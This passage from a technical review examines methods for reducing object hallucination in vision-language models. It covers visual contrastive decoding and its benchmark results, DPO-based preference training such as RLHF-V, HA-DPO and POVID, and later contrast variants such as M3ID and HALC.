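| fork | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
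| knife | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |

Adding noise to the image hardly changes the logit for "knife", which comes mostly from the language prior, but greatly lowers the logit for "fork", which depends on the image. If these were the only two candidates, contrastive decoding would raise the probability of "fork" from 43% to 67%. Greedy decoding would switch to "fork" at any α above 0.3.

Now suppose the noisy image gives logits of 1.9 for "fork" and 1.2 for "knife". The logits then fall by 0.1 and 1.1, and the new scores are 2.1 and 3.4. The probability of "fork" drops from 43% to 21%, so VCD has made the hallucinated "knife" more likely.

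In the second case, the model might predict a fork next to any plate, while a shiny edge on the napkin looks a little like a blade. Noise hides the edge and lowers the logit of "knife", so the formula raises that word's score. VCD favors words whose logits depend on the picture, even when the model has misread it. The experiments by Che and colleagues described earlier, in which blanking a few image tokens removed most invented objects, suggest that such misleading patches are common in at least some pictures.

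Yes/no questions carry a similar risk. If noise makes a model more likely to answer "no" in general, the subtraction pushes it towards "yes", whether or not the object is in the image.

Bendre and colleagues later plotted VCD's adjustment for every object word among the ten most probable candidates, using LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL. The values hovered around zero, with no visible separation between real and invented objects. VCD depends on real objects getting the larger bonus, and the plots show no sign that they do.

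### The reported results

Leng and colleagues tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, each with a language model of about 7 billion parameters. They used all nine sets of POPE questions (three image collections, each in three versions) and averaged five runs. With α set to 1 and ρ to 0.1, accuracy rose for every model on every set, by up to 5.8 percentage points, and F1 rose by up to 7.4.

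The table gives the COCO results, in percent, without and with VCD. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall, using the fact that half of POPE's questions are about absent objects.

| Model and version | Accuracy | "Yes" for present objects | "Yes" for absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 83.3 → 87.7 | 72.8 → 83.3 | 6.2 → 7.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 79.0 → 80.9 | 72.8 → 83.3 | 14.8 → 21.5 |
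| Qwen-VL, random | 84.7 → 88.6 | 72.8 → 81.9 | 3.3 → 4.6 |
| Qwen-VL, adversarial | 82.3 → 84.3 | 72.6 → 82.1 | 8.1 → 13.5 |
| InstructBLIP, random | 80.7 → 84.5 | 79.2 → 79.3 | 17.8 → 10.3 |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 75.8 → 79.6 | 79.0 → 79.4 | 27.3 → 20.3 |

Only InstructBLIP improved as intended, by answering "yes" less often about absent objects. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL did so more often on all nine question sets. Their accuracy rose because they also answered "yes" about many objects in the images that they had previously missed. Leng and colleagues note that recall drove the gains for these two models, but still present the results as a reduction in hallucination.

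They also used MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions in 14 subtasks, each worth up to 200 points. On the four subtasks they chose to measure hallucination (existence, count, position and colour), contrastive decoding raised the combined score of LLaVA-1.5 from 565 to 605, InstructBLIP from 380 to 448 and Qwen-VL from 587 to 597. The gain for Qwen-VL is well within the variation between runs. The position score improved only for LLaVA-1.5.

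The paper has less evidence on free descriptions, and no CHAIR scores. GPT-4V used a 10-point scale to grade answers to 60 questions about 24 images, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy grade rose from 3.23 to 4.15 with VCD. Its grade for detail also rose, so shorter or vaguer answers don't explain the improvement. In one example, the unmodified model described a man ironing clothes while standing on a wine rack, whereas with VCD it described him ironing on a table on the back of a taxi.

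An appendix extends the POPE test to models with 13 billion parameters. The larger LLaVA-1.5 improved about as much as the 7-billion version. For InstructBLIP, the accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and standard deviations with VCD match the 7-billion version's to the last decimal. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the InstructBLIP rows are not evidence that VCD works at the larger size.

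### The sampled baseline

In all of the main comparisons, the model without VCD used direct sampling, with no tokens excluded. This is a poor way to answer yes/no questions, because a model that assigns 80% probability to the right answer will still give the wrong one a fifth of the time. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) lists LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy as 81.3% with nucleus sampling and 84.8% with greedy decoding.

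VCD sampled as well, but only from the tokens that passed the plausibility constraint. When "yes" and "no" are the only likely tokens, a ρ of 0.1 removes the less probable one whenever its probability is below about 9%. The constraint can therefore raise accuracy without any subtraction. O'Brien and Lewis had noticed in September 2023 that the constraint alone improved single sampled answers to mathematics problems, because it brought sampling closer to greedy decoding. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) later made this a central criticism of VCD.

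Leng and colleagues compared other decoding rules in their appendix, using LLaVA-1.5 and the random COCO questions. Top-k sampling draws from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Temperatures above 1 make the draw more random, and temperatures below 1 make it less random.

| Decoding rule | Accuracy without VCD | Accuracy with VCD | Gain |
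|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k (50), temperature 1.5 | 79.3 | 87.0 | 7.7 |
| Top-k (50) | 83.0 | 87.5 | 4.5 |
| Direct sampling | 83.3 | 87.7 | 4.4 |
| Top-p (0.9) | 84.9 | 87.8 | 2.9 |
| Top-k (50), temperature 0.7 | 85.2 | 87.9 | 2.8 |
| Greedy | 87.1 | 88.5 | 1.4 |

VCD's gain shrinks as the baseline becomes less random. Switching LLaVA-1.5 from direct sampling to greedy decoding alone adds 3.8 points without extra computation, which leaves it less than a point behind VCD with sampling. Adding VCD to greedy decoding gains another 1.4 points, but precision drops from 97.3% to 91.8% because the model says that nearly 8% of absent objects are present, up from about 2%.

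The tests of VCD's settings on MME support the same conclusion. LLaVA-1.5's total score on the perception subtasks changed little as α varied between 0.25 and 1, staying between 1,313 and 1,341. The constraint had a larger effect. Without it, the total was 1,299, slightly above the 1,279 from direct sampling. With the constraint set to ρ = 0.5, the total was 1,474. A stricter constraint leaves fewer tokens to sample from, so at least part of that rise probably comes from reduced randomness.

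LLaVA-1.5's developers had published stronger results a month before VCD appeared. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used greedy decoding and reported a perception score of 1,510.7 on MME and F1 scores of 87.3%, 86.1% and 84.2% on the three COCO versions of POPE. LLaVA-1.5 with VCD did no better, scoring 87.2%, 85.1% and 81.3% on POPE. The two teams may have worded their prompts differently, so the decoding rule may not account for the whole gap.

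At the end of 2023, none of this had hurt VCD's reputation. The prevailing view was that distorting the image brings out a model's language prior, and that subtracting the result leaves an answer closer to what the image shows. The evidence for this was the noise experiments, the consistent gains over sampling on POPE and MME, and the small test graded by GPT-4V. VCD was also easy to try, because it needed no training and worked with existing models. The example in the code repository turns sampling on, so people who followed it would have started from the paper's setup. In April 2024, the computer vision conference CVPR named the paper a highlight, a distinction given to about 12% of accepted papers. By then, other groups were building their own contrast branches.

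A less favorable comparison had appeared in March 2024 in *Pensieve*, which proposed a rival method. In its tests of LLaVA-1.5, VCD was less accurate than greedy decoding on the adversarial POPE questions for all three image collections: 82.0% against 83.6% for COCO, 76.0% against 78.9% for A-OKVQA, and 78.0% against 80.9% for GQA.

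## 2023: the first preference training against invented objects

While VCD corrects a model's scores as it generates text, several groups in 2023 tried changing the model's parameters instead. The obvious method, training on better descriptions, doesn't directly penalise an invented word.

### What imitation leaves out

Developers teach a vision-language model to answer questions by having it imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For each example, training reduces

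loss = −Σ log p(next token | image, question, earlier tokens)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the example. Suppose a good description of the sink photograph says "next to the sink there is a sponge". Training on it raises the probability of "sponge", and since probabilities add up to one, other words must lose. The push on each losing word's logit is proportional to its current probability. "Knife" therefore falls because it is likely, and a plate that really is in the picture would fall for the same reason.

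Training a model to imitate example answers can also teach it to guess. Sun and colleagues point out that the people who write those answers don't know what the model can make out in the picture. If an answer mentions a detail that the model can't see, the model can reproduce it only by inferring it from the scene.

In an experiment in *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues took a model they had already trained against hallucination and had it imitate 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V, a much stronger system. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its responses with an invented object rose from 21.9% to 45.2%.

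Training a model to imitate short, reliable answers worked better. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their base model, Muffin, on VQAv2, a collection of human-answered questions about photographs. The share of responses with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 65.1%, but the share with an invented object barely changed, from 33.6% to 34.3%.

### Learning from comparisons

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same image and question, one marked as better. If the better response mentions the sponge and the other mentions the knife, training can specifically make the first more likely and the second less likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert answers.

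To learn from such choices, researchers usually assume that each response y to an input x (here, the image and the question) has a numerical reward r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = exp(r(x, y⁺)) / [exp(r(x, y⁺)) + exp(r(x, y⁻))] = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)). The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when they are equal and 73% when the preferred response's reward is higher by 1.

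Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two stages. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses that people chose. They then let the language model write its own responses and adjust it to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where p is the model in training, p_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores mean something.

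In September 2023, Sun and colleagues applied RLHF to LLaVA to produce LLaVA-RLHF. They collected 10,000 comparisons for $3,000. Crowdworkers chose the response with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only in a tie.

The first reward models started as copies of the vision-language model, so they sometimes missed things it had invented. The language model also learned to score well by writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model written facts about each picture, such as the five human captions that come with a COCO photograph. If a response mentions a dog and none of the captions does, the reward model can use the mismatch to lower the score. Sun and colleagues also deducted points for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

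The table shows their results for models with 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-Bench is a general test in which GPT-4 grades the answers. Higher is better in all three columns.

| Training | MMHal-Bench | POPE (F1) | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA data, imitation only | 1.3 | 76.0 | 81.0 |
| Better data, imitation only | 1.8 | 82.7 | 86.3 |
| Better data, then ordinary RLHF | 1.8 | 82.7 | 93.4 |
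| Better data, then RLHF with facts | 2.1 | 81.5 | 94.1 |

Ordinary RLHF raised GPT-4's ratings of the answers but didn't reduce hallucination. Supplying the facts raised the MMHal-Bench score, while the POPE score fell slightly. The deductions for wrong answers may also have contributed to the MMHal-Bench gain. All of the improvement on POPE came from imitation training, where the new data included 83,000 yes/no questions, the format that POPE uses.

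One of the team's examples is a question about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle in a picture where nobody is riding it. The original LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman. LLaVA-RLHF answered that the gender couldn't be determined and described a motorcycle parked at the side of the road, but it still went on to discuss what the rider's gender might be.

### How DPO does without a reward model

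RLHF requires several large networks at once and can be unstable. In May 2023, Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same goal can be reached with a much simpler loss, direct preference optimisation (DPO). The derivation has four steps.

The first is to find the model that would maximise the RLHF objective if the rewards were known. Define

p\*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of p_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. For a given input, the objective can then be rewritten as

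β log Z(x) − β × KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on the model in training. The second reaches its maximum, zero, when p equals p\*, so p\* is the best possible model. It multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the reference model had only two possible responses, one mentioning the sponge (40%) and one mentioning the knife (60%), and the sponge response had a reward 0.1 higher. The best model would mention the sponge 64% of the time with β = 0.1, but only 42% of the time with β = 1.

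This formula is of little direct use, because nobody can compute a sum over every possible text. The second step is to solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [p\*(y|x) / p_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Any model therefore implies a reward for each response, which depends on how much more likely that model is to produce the response than the reference model is.

The third step inserts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses have the same image and question, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels.

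Finally, Rafailov and colleagues replace the unknown p\* with the model in training and choose its parameters to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [change(y⁺) − change(y⁻)] )

where change(y) = log p(y|x) − log p_ref(y|x), the amount by which training has raised or lowered the response's log-probability. Training needs only the pairs, the model and its frozen copy.

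A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If two descriptions begin with the same words, the terms for those words cancel when one sum is subtracted from the other. The first terms that can differ are those for the first differing words, such as "sponge" and "knife". After that, even identical words can have different probabilities, because the text before them differs.

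The size of each training step depends on how well the model already separates the two responses. The gradient contains the factor σ(−β × [change(y⁺) − change(y⁻)]), which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap between the two changes grows. The factor falls to about 0.05 at a gap of 30 when β = 0.1, and at a gap of 6 when β = 0.5. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make a language model's output degenerate.

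### When the preferred response becomes less likely

At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both changes are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.693. Suppose that β is 0.1, and that training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and that of the rejected one by 6. Then

loss = −log σ(0.1 × [−1 − (−6)]) = −log σ(0.5) = 0.474

The loss has improved even though the preferred response is now only 37% as probable as before, because the DPO loss falls whenever the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities widens. Raising the preferred response's log-probability by 5 and leaving the rejected one's unchanged would give the same loss.

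Lowering the probability of some answers raises the probability of others. For example, a model asked to name in one word what lies next to the sink might give "sponge" a probability of 30%, "knife" 50% and all other answers 20%. After the changes above, "sponge" is at 11%, "knife" at 0.1% and the others at 89%. If most of that 89% belongs to "fork", which isn't in the picture either, the model has replaced one invented object with another.

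DPO can make preferred responses less probable in practice, at least with text. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes using DPO to train two language models to refuse unsafe requests. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. As the loss fell, the preferred refusals became less probable along with the rejected ones, and the refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In a smaller experiment with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one, the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. The same risk may apply to pairs of image descriptions that differ in a few corrected words, since they are also very similar.

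The formula also doesn't require the gap to come from the image. In *Context Blindness in DPO*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) found that removing a helpful caption from the input barely changed the gap. From 2024, other researchers designed losses that make the preference depend on the image.

### Errors marked by people

A choice between two long descriptions gives little information about individual objects, because the better description may still include an invented chair and the worse one may be wrong only about a cup.

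*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, August 2023) had already tried finer labels. Ten annotators read 16,000 descriptions that InstructBLIP had written for COCO photographs and marked parts of sentences as accurate, inaccurate or analysis (subjective interpretation that the picture can't settle). The team then adapted DPO to work without preference pairs, raising the probability of accurate passages, lowering that of inaccurate ones and ignoring the rest. In a human evaluation, this reduced InstructBLIP's hallucination rate by 41%.

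Gunjal and colleagues got a larger reduction, 55%, without changing InstructBLIP. They trained a reward model on the same labels, generated 64 descriptions of each picture and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This is a useful comparison for the training method, but generating 64 descriptions for every answer takes a lot of compute.

Labels of this kind mark "knife" as wrong but don't provide a replacement. In December 2023, *RLHF-V* added corrections. Annotators rewrote the wrong parts of about 1,400 responses by Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model, and left the rest unchanged. Each original became the rejected response and its corrected version the preferred one. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. Of the corrections, 41% concerned objects, 20% positions and 16.5% numbers.

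Yu and colleagues also gave the corrected parts more weight in the loss. In place of the plain sum of log-probabilities, they used

score(y) = [sum over unchanged tokens + γ × sum over corrected tokens] / N

with γ = 5. N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones, so longer responses don't score higher just because of their length. If 6 of 60 tokens are corrections, their share of the total weight rises from 10% to 36%.

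In the team's human evaluation, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, the 34.8% reduction highlighted in the paper's abstract. The test had 146 questions, so 17 fewer responses contained an invented object. On Object HalBench, the share fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, slightly below GPT-4V's 13.6%. However, GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per response, and the two models invented about the same proportion of the objects they mentioned (7.5% and 7.3%).

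The corrections seem to have mattered more than the extra weight. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs gave the same rate of invented objects, 21.9%. The overall hallucination rate was 57.5%, against 55.5% with the weighting, a difference of three responses. The final model's training also included the VQAv2 fine-tuning described earlier, which lowered the overall rate from 74.7% to 65.1%. Preference training then lowered it to 55.5%. For invented objects, the whole improvement came from preference training.

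The gains were smaller when Yu and colleagues used the same corrections to train LLaVA. The number of hallucinations fell by 13.8% and the share of responses containing any by 5.9%. This may be because the corrections targeted Muffin's mistakes, and LLaVA makes different ones. Later researchers paid much more attention to on-policy data, meaning responses generated by the model being trained.

### Errors marked or written by GPT-4

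Human correction is slow, so other groups used GPT-4 instead. Zhao, Wang and colleagues published a method called HA-DPO in *Beyond Hallucinations* in late November 2023. They had the model describe 2,000 pictures from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed annotations of objects, attributes and relationships. GPT-4 compared each description with the annotations, without access to the picture, and rewrote any sentence it classified as hallucinated.

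The corrected descriptions were partly in GPT-4's style and the originals in the model's own, so a model could reduce the loss by learning to tell the two styles apart. In tests with MiniGPT-4, training on such pairs made the model repeat itself. At β = 0.1, 23.9% of the two-word sequences in a description were distinct, compared with 91.7% before training.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite both versions of each description three times, keeping their content. The share of distinct sequences then stayed at 83.5%. The rewriting also produced more data, and questions and answers based on the descriptions brought the total to about 16,000 pairs. For MiniGPT-4, the team added an ordinary imitation loss to keep training stable.

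The accuracy of the labels depended on the annotations being complete. In one example, a model described skiers on a slope with trees in the background and a blue sky. GPT-4 marked the trees and the sky as hallucinations because the annotations didn't mention them. Annotations can omit objects that are in the picture, so some pairs probably taught the model to leave out real things. When Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgements on about 250 sentences, 88.3% were right with the annotations alone and 95.8% with extra facts added by people. They used the extra facts for evaluation but relied on the annotations for the training pairs.

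The table gives their results on the adversarial version of POPE and on their own test, in which GPT-4 judges every sentence of 200 descriptions. All figures are percentages, measured before and after HA-DPO. The two "yes" columns are calculated from the published precision and yes rates.

| Model | POPE accuracy | "Yes" for present objects | "Yes" for absent objects | Hallucinated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
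| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 51.3 → 75.7 | 99.7 → 78.3 | 97.1 → 27.0 | 47.3 → 44.4 |
| InstructBLIP (13B) | 74.5 → 80.7 | 93.9 → 86.1 | 44.9 → 24.7 | 51.2 → 49.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 79.8 → 81.5 | 90.7 → 87.7 | 31.1 → 24.7 | 36.7 → 34.0 |

The main result was a 35-point rise in MiniGPT-4's accuracy on the random version of POPE, from 51.1% to 86.1%. But the original model answered "yes" to almost every question, so much of that gain came from learning to answer "no". Scores for its descriptions improved by only about three points, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination remained severe.

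Unlike VCD, which had made LLaVA-1.5 say "yes" more often, HA-DPO made it say "yes" less often. The drop was larger for absent objects than for present ones. Both methods raised accuracy, but only HA-DPO reduced false claims that an object was there. HA-DPO also lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on the reasoning part of MME from 356 to 314.

Zhou, Cui and colleagues, whose work on co-occurring objects appeared earlier, published the POVID method in February 2024 in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*. They started from 17,000 answers in LLaVA's own training data and had GPT-4V add plausible mistakes. For a picture of two men in a boat with a television, for example, it added fishing poles. They used the original answer as the preferred response and the altered one as the rejected response.

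This avoids having to find errors, since GPT-4V writes them, but it relies on the originals being correct. Sun and colleagues had warned that LLaVA's training data sometimes doesn't match the pictures. A text-only GPT-4 wrote that data from captions and object positions.

POVID's second stage borrows VCD's idea and uses it in training. The model looks at a noisy copy of the picture and, at each position in the original answer, guesses the next token from the correct words before it. After "There are a knife and", for instance, noise can make "fork" more probable than the correct "plate". These guesses form a second rejected response, and the quantity inside σ becomes

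a × change(original answer, clean picture) − b × change(altered answer, clean picture) − c × change(guesses, noisy picture)

where a, b and c are fixed weights. The guesses change as training goes on, so the model keeps receiving examples of its current mistakes.

On LLaVA-1.5, POVID reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 66.8% to 31.8%. The altered answers alone lowered it to 39.6%, and the noisy pictures alone to 50.4%.

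### Comparing the data and the cost

The five projects differ in who marked the error, how finely, and how much work it took:

| Method | Who marked the error | What they marked | Labels and training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | People | Parts of sentences | 16,000 descriptions |
| LLaVA-RLHF | People | The better of two responses | 10,000 comparisons, $3,000 |
| HA-DPO | GPT-4, using annotations | Sentences, then whole rewritten responses | 2,000 pictures; under an hour on eight A100 processors for LLaVA-1.5 |
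| RLHF-V | People | Words and phrases, with corrections | 1,400 responses; under an hour on eight A100s |
| POVID | GPT-4V, which wrote the errors | Whole responses with known changes | 17,000 answers; about six hours on one A100 |

With DPO, training took little effort. Most of the work went into the labels, and one fine-grained label could replace many coarse ones. Yu and colleagues got roughly the same hallucination rate from training their model on 200 of their own corrections as on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons. In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) explain that coarse labels are inefficient because a preference between whole responses doesn't identify the tokens responsible for it.

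Zhou and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the time by training LLaVA-1.5 with DPO on data from several groups. The first two columns are CHAIR's per-caption and per-object hallucination rates, where lower is better. The last is GPT-4's grade for detailed descriptions on LLaVA-Bench.

| Training data | Captions with an invention | Invented objects | POPE | Description grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
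| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.9 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 54.0 | 9.3 | 81.5 | 43.3 |
| RLHF-V | 44.6 | 7.9 | 86.2 | 56.1 |
| POVID, both stages | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.9 | 60.1 |

Corrections again did better than comparisons, even though there were far fewer of them. POVID's lead over RLHF-V is weaker evidence of better data, because POVID had about 12 times as many examples and an additional training stage. With the altered answers alone, POVID's figure is 39.6%, compared with 44.6% for RLHF-V.

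The base model's starting point of 66.8% is also unusually high. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024) measured 51.2% for the same model in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*. They also list 35.2% for POVID, taken from another paper. With those numbers, POVID's advantage over the base model is less than half as large as in the original study.

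Fu and colleagues also tested HA-DPO on AMBER. The average share of invented objects in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions fell from 7.6% to 6.4%, but coverage also fell, from 51.8% to 49.7%. Researchers examined this trade-off more closely in 2026.

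## 2024: other ways to build the contrast

The noise that VCD adds to the image is crude because it hides both real objects and misleading patches. In 2024, several groups kept the subtraction but looked for a contrast branch that would reproduce the model's mistakes more reliably.

### Removing the image or changing the instruction

The most direct way to measure the language prior is to run the model without a picture. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) introduces M3ID, a method based on this idea. The researchers compared LLaVA's word probabilities with and without the image while the model wrote captions, and found that the two grew more alike as the text lengthened. After about 30 tokens, the top-ranked word was usually the same in both.

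They treat this as a memory of the image that fades. Let l_img be a word's log-probability with the image, l_txt its log-probability without it, and l\* the log-probability from an ideal model that never forgets the picture. They assume that

l_img(w) = γ_t × l\*(w) + (1 − γ_t) × l_txt(w), with γ_t = exp(−λt)

where t is the number of tokens written so far and λ sets how fast the memory fades. Solving for l\* gives the score that M3ID uses:

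l\*(w) = l_img(w) + [(1 − γ_t) / γ_t] × [l_img(w) − l_txt(w)]

This is VCD's formula with no image in the contrast branch and a contrast strength α of exp(λt) − 1. At λ = 0.02, the best value tested, α is about 0.2 after 10 tokens, 1 after 35 and 6.4 after 100.

The difference l_img − l_txt is the pointwise mutual information between the word and the image. It is positive if the image makes the word more likely and zero if the image makes no difference. This term dominates late in a long description, so M3ID then chooses words by how much the image raises their probability and much less by how probable they are overall.

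On its own, that rule would penalise words that are predictable without the image, such as "of" or the "butter" in "peanut butter". M3ID therefore skips the correction whenever the top token's probability exceeds a threshold, which is 0.3 in the best captioning setting. This also prevents M3ID from correcting hallucinations to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold. For example, if the model ranks "knife" first with a probability of 40%, M3ID writes "knife" even if the image doesn't show one.

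The table gives results, in percent, for a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model older than LLaVA-1.5. The method in the middle row uses the same image-free contrast branch with a constant α and VCD's plausibility constraint.

| Decoding | Invented objects, short / detailed | Captions with an invention, short / detailed | Coverage, short / detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 0.2 | 8.1 / 10.1 | 17.5 / 35.6 | 53.3 / 71.1 |
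| No image, constant α | 6.3 / 10.1 | 14.8 / 33.7 | 55.2 / 69.9 |
| M3ID | 5.9 / 8.8 | 13.8 / 28.8 | 55.1 / 67.4 |

In short captions, most of the gain came from the constant contrast. The growing correction mattered more in detailed captions, but the model also named fewer of the real objects in them, a trade-off that a 2026 retest examined. The 13-billion-parameter version did not have this loss. M3ID always takes the top-scoring word, while the baseline samples at a temperature of 0.2. This difference matters less than it did for VCD, because at that temperature a word favored 60% to 40% is chosen about 88% of the time.

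Too strong a correction makes the model omit objects that are in the image. With λ at 0.1, coverage fell to 45.5%. In one example, the model described a dog on a leash but left out the man beside it, presumably because the words "dog on a leash" already make a person likely.

On POPE, M3ID raised the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 63.8% to 77.5% and lowered the share of questions it answered "yes" from 83.7% to 61.8%. Much of the accuracy gain came from correcting the model's strong bias towards "yes".

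*Instruction contrastive decoding* (ICD) keeps the image and changes the instruction. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (2024) adds a prefix such as "You are a confused object detector" in the contrast branch. In InstructBLIP, the instruction also reaches the component that extracts information from the image, so a deceptive prefix can disturb the match between image and text, as *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) explains. LLaVA-1.5 encodes the image without the instruction, so the prefix can act only inside the language model.

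All of ICD's original experiments used sampling. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2024) report discouraging results for ICD on LLaVA-1.5 in *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization*. On the adversarial COCO questions, accuracy rose from 79.0% with sampling to 79.7% with ICD, but the published precision and recall imply that the model answered "yes" to 31% of questions about absent objects, up from 15%. The share of detailed descriptions with an invented object rose from 50.0% to 50.8%.

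### Keeping only some of the image tokens

*Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) argues that adding noise or odd instructions ignores how the image and text relate, and may add random uncertainty instead of bringing out the errors the model is inclined to make. Its method, SID, gives the contrast branch the whole image for the first few layers of the language model, then keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention. The selection depends on the text so far, so it can change from word to word. *Towards Robust Multimodal Learning in the Open World* (2025) gives the rationale that these low-attention tokens lead the model to name things by association, and compares example captions from SID and greedy decoding. *CRoPS* (2026) notes that SID, unlike M3ID, uses a constant contrast strength.

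According to *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (2024), vision-language models put too much attention on a few "blind" image tokens, while tokens with little attention often carry the details that identify an object. The paper's method, AvisC, feeds the blind tokens to the contrast branch and subtracts that branch's output, which reduces the blind tokens' influence. The paper reports better results than earlier decoding methods on POPE, MME and AMBER.

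SID's explanation is thus that the least attended tokens cause hallucination, whereas AvisC's is that they provide evidence against it. Both report improvements. Removing almost any large share of image tokens may create a usable contrast branch, or the gains may come from something other than the choice of tokens, which controlled tests examined in 2025 and 2026. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) gives another reason to doubt AvisC's explanation. About 69.8% of the blind tokens lay on the background, compared with 69.0% of randomly chosen tokens, so AvisC's rule often selects parts of real objects.

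### Comparing crops and layers

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *HALC*, started from the observation that a model may recognise an object in a close-up that it misses in the full picture. In their example, a man on a beach holds a clock and the model calls it a surfboard. For 84.5% of the errors they studied, they found a crop that led to the right answer. But an automatic search found only 54%, and they chose the rest by hand. The search also needed the right answer to tell whether a crop had worked.

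HALC has no such knowledge, so it tries several crops:

1. A language tool checks whether the word just written could describe an object, an attribute or a relation. If not, HALC leaves it alone.
2. An outside detector, Grounding DINO, finds the region that best fits the word. It can often find the right region even when the word is wrong, as with the surfboard.
3. HALC takes four crops around that region, each 1.6 times as wide and high as the last, and runs the model on each.
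4. It contrasts pairs of crops in both directions, since it can't tell which crop is better, and takes the top word from each contrast.
5. BLIP, a network that scores how well text fits a picture, compares the resulting candidates with the full image and picks the best.

HALC's published settings suggest that subtraction plays a small part. Its α is 0.05, a twentieth of VCD's, so each contrast is almost the same as predicting the word from one crop alone. The step that selects the six most different pairs also has no effect, because four crops make only six pairs. Most of the reduction in hallucination probably comes from the crops and the BLIP score. In a small test, replacing BLIP with a random choice raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 22.0% to 26.6%.

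Compared with greedy decoding, its main baseline, HALC lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5 descriptions containing an invented object from 20.8% to 13.8%, with descriptions limited to 64 tokens. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee and Song, 2025) later found a smaller drop, from 22.1% to 18.6%. VCD did slightly worse than greedy decoding in both sets of tests, at 23.3% in the first and 23.2% in the second.

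DoLa, which Chuang and colleagues introduced for text-only models in 2023, builds the contrast within a single run, so it needs no second image. It converts the internal state of an earlier layer into word scores and subtracts them from the final layer's scores, on the reasoning that factual knowledge shows up more strongly in later layers. DoLa made little difference for LLaVA-1.5. The share of captions with an invented object was 20.8% with greedy decoding and 21.0% with DoLa in HALC's tests, and 22.1% and 21.4% in Lee and Song's. Both layers have access to the complete image, so the difference between them doesn't isolate what the image contributes. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes a related method, DeCo, which adds knowledge to the final layer to stop language priors from suppressing visual information.

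### Training a model to hallucinate

Contrastive decoding can also supply data for preference training. Favero and colleagues used M3ID's captions as the preferred responses. For the rejected responses, they kept the first sentence and had the model continue without the image. Training on 10,000 such pairs lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of invented objects in short captions only from 5.9% to 5.7%, but raised its POPE accuracy from 70.3% to 74.4%.

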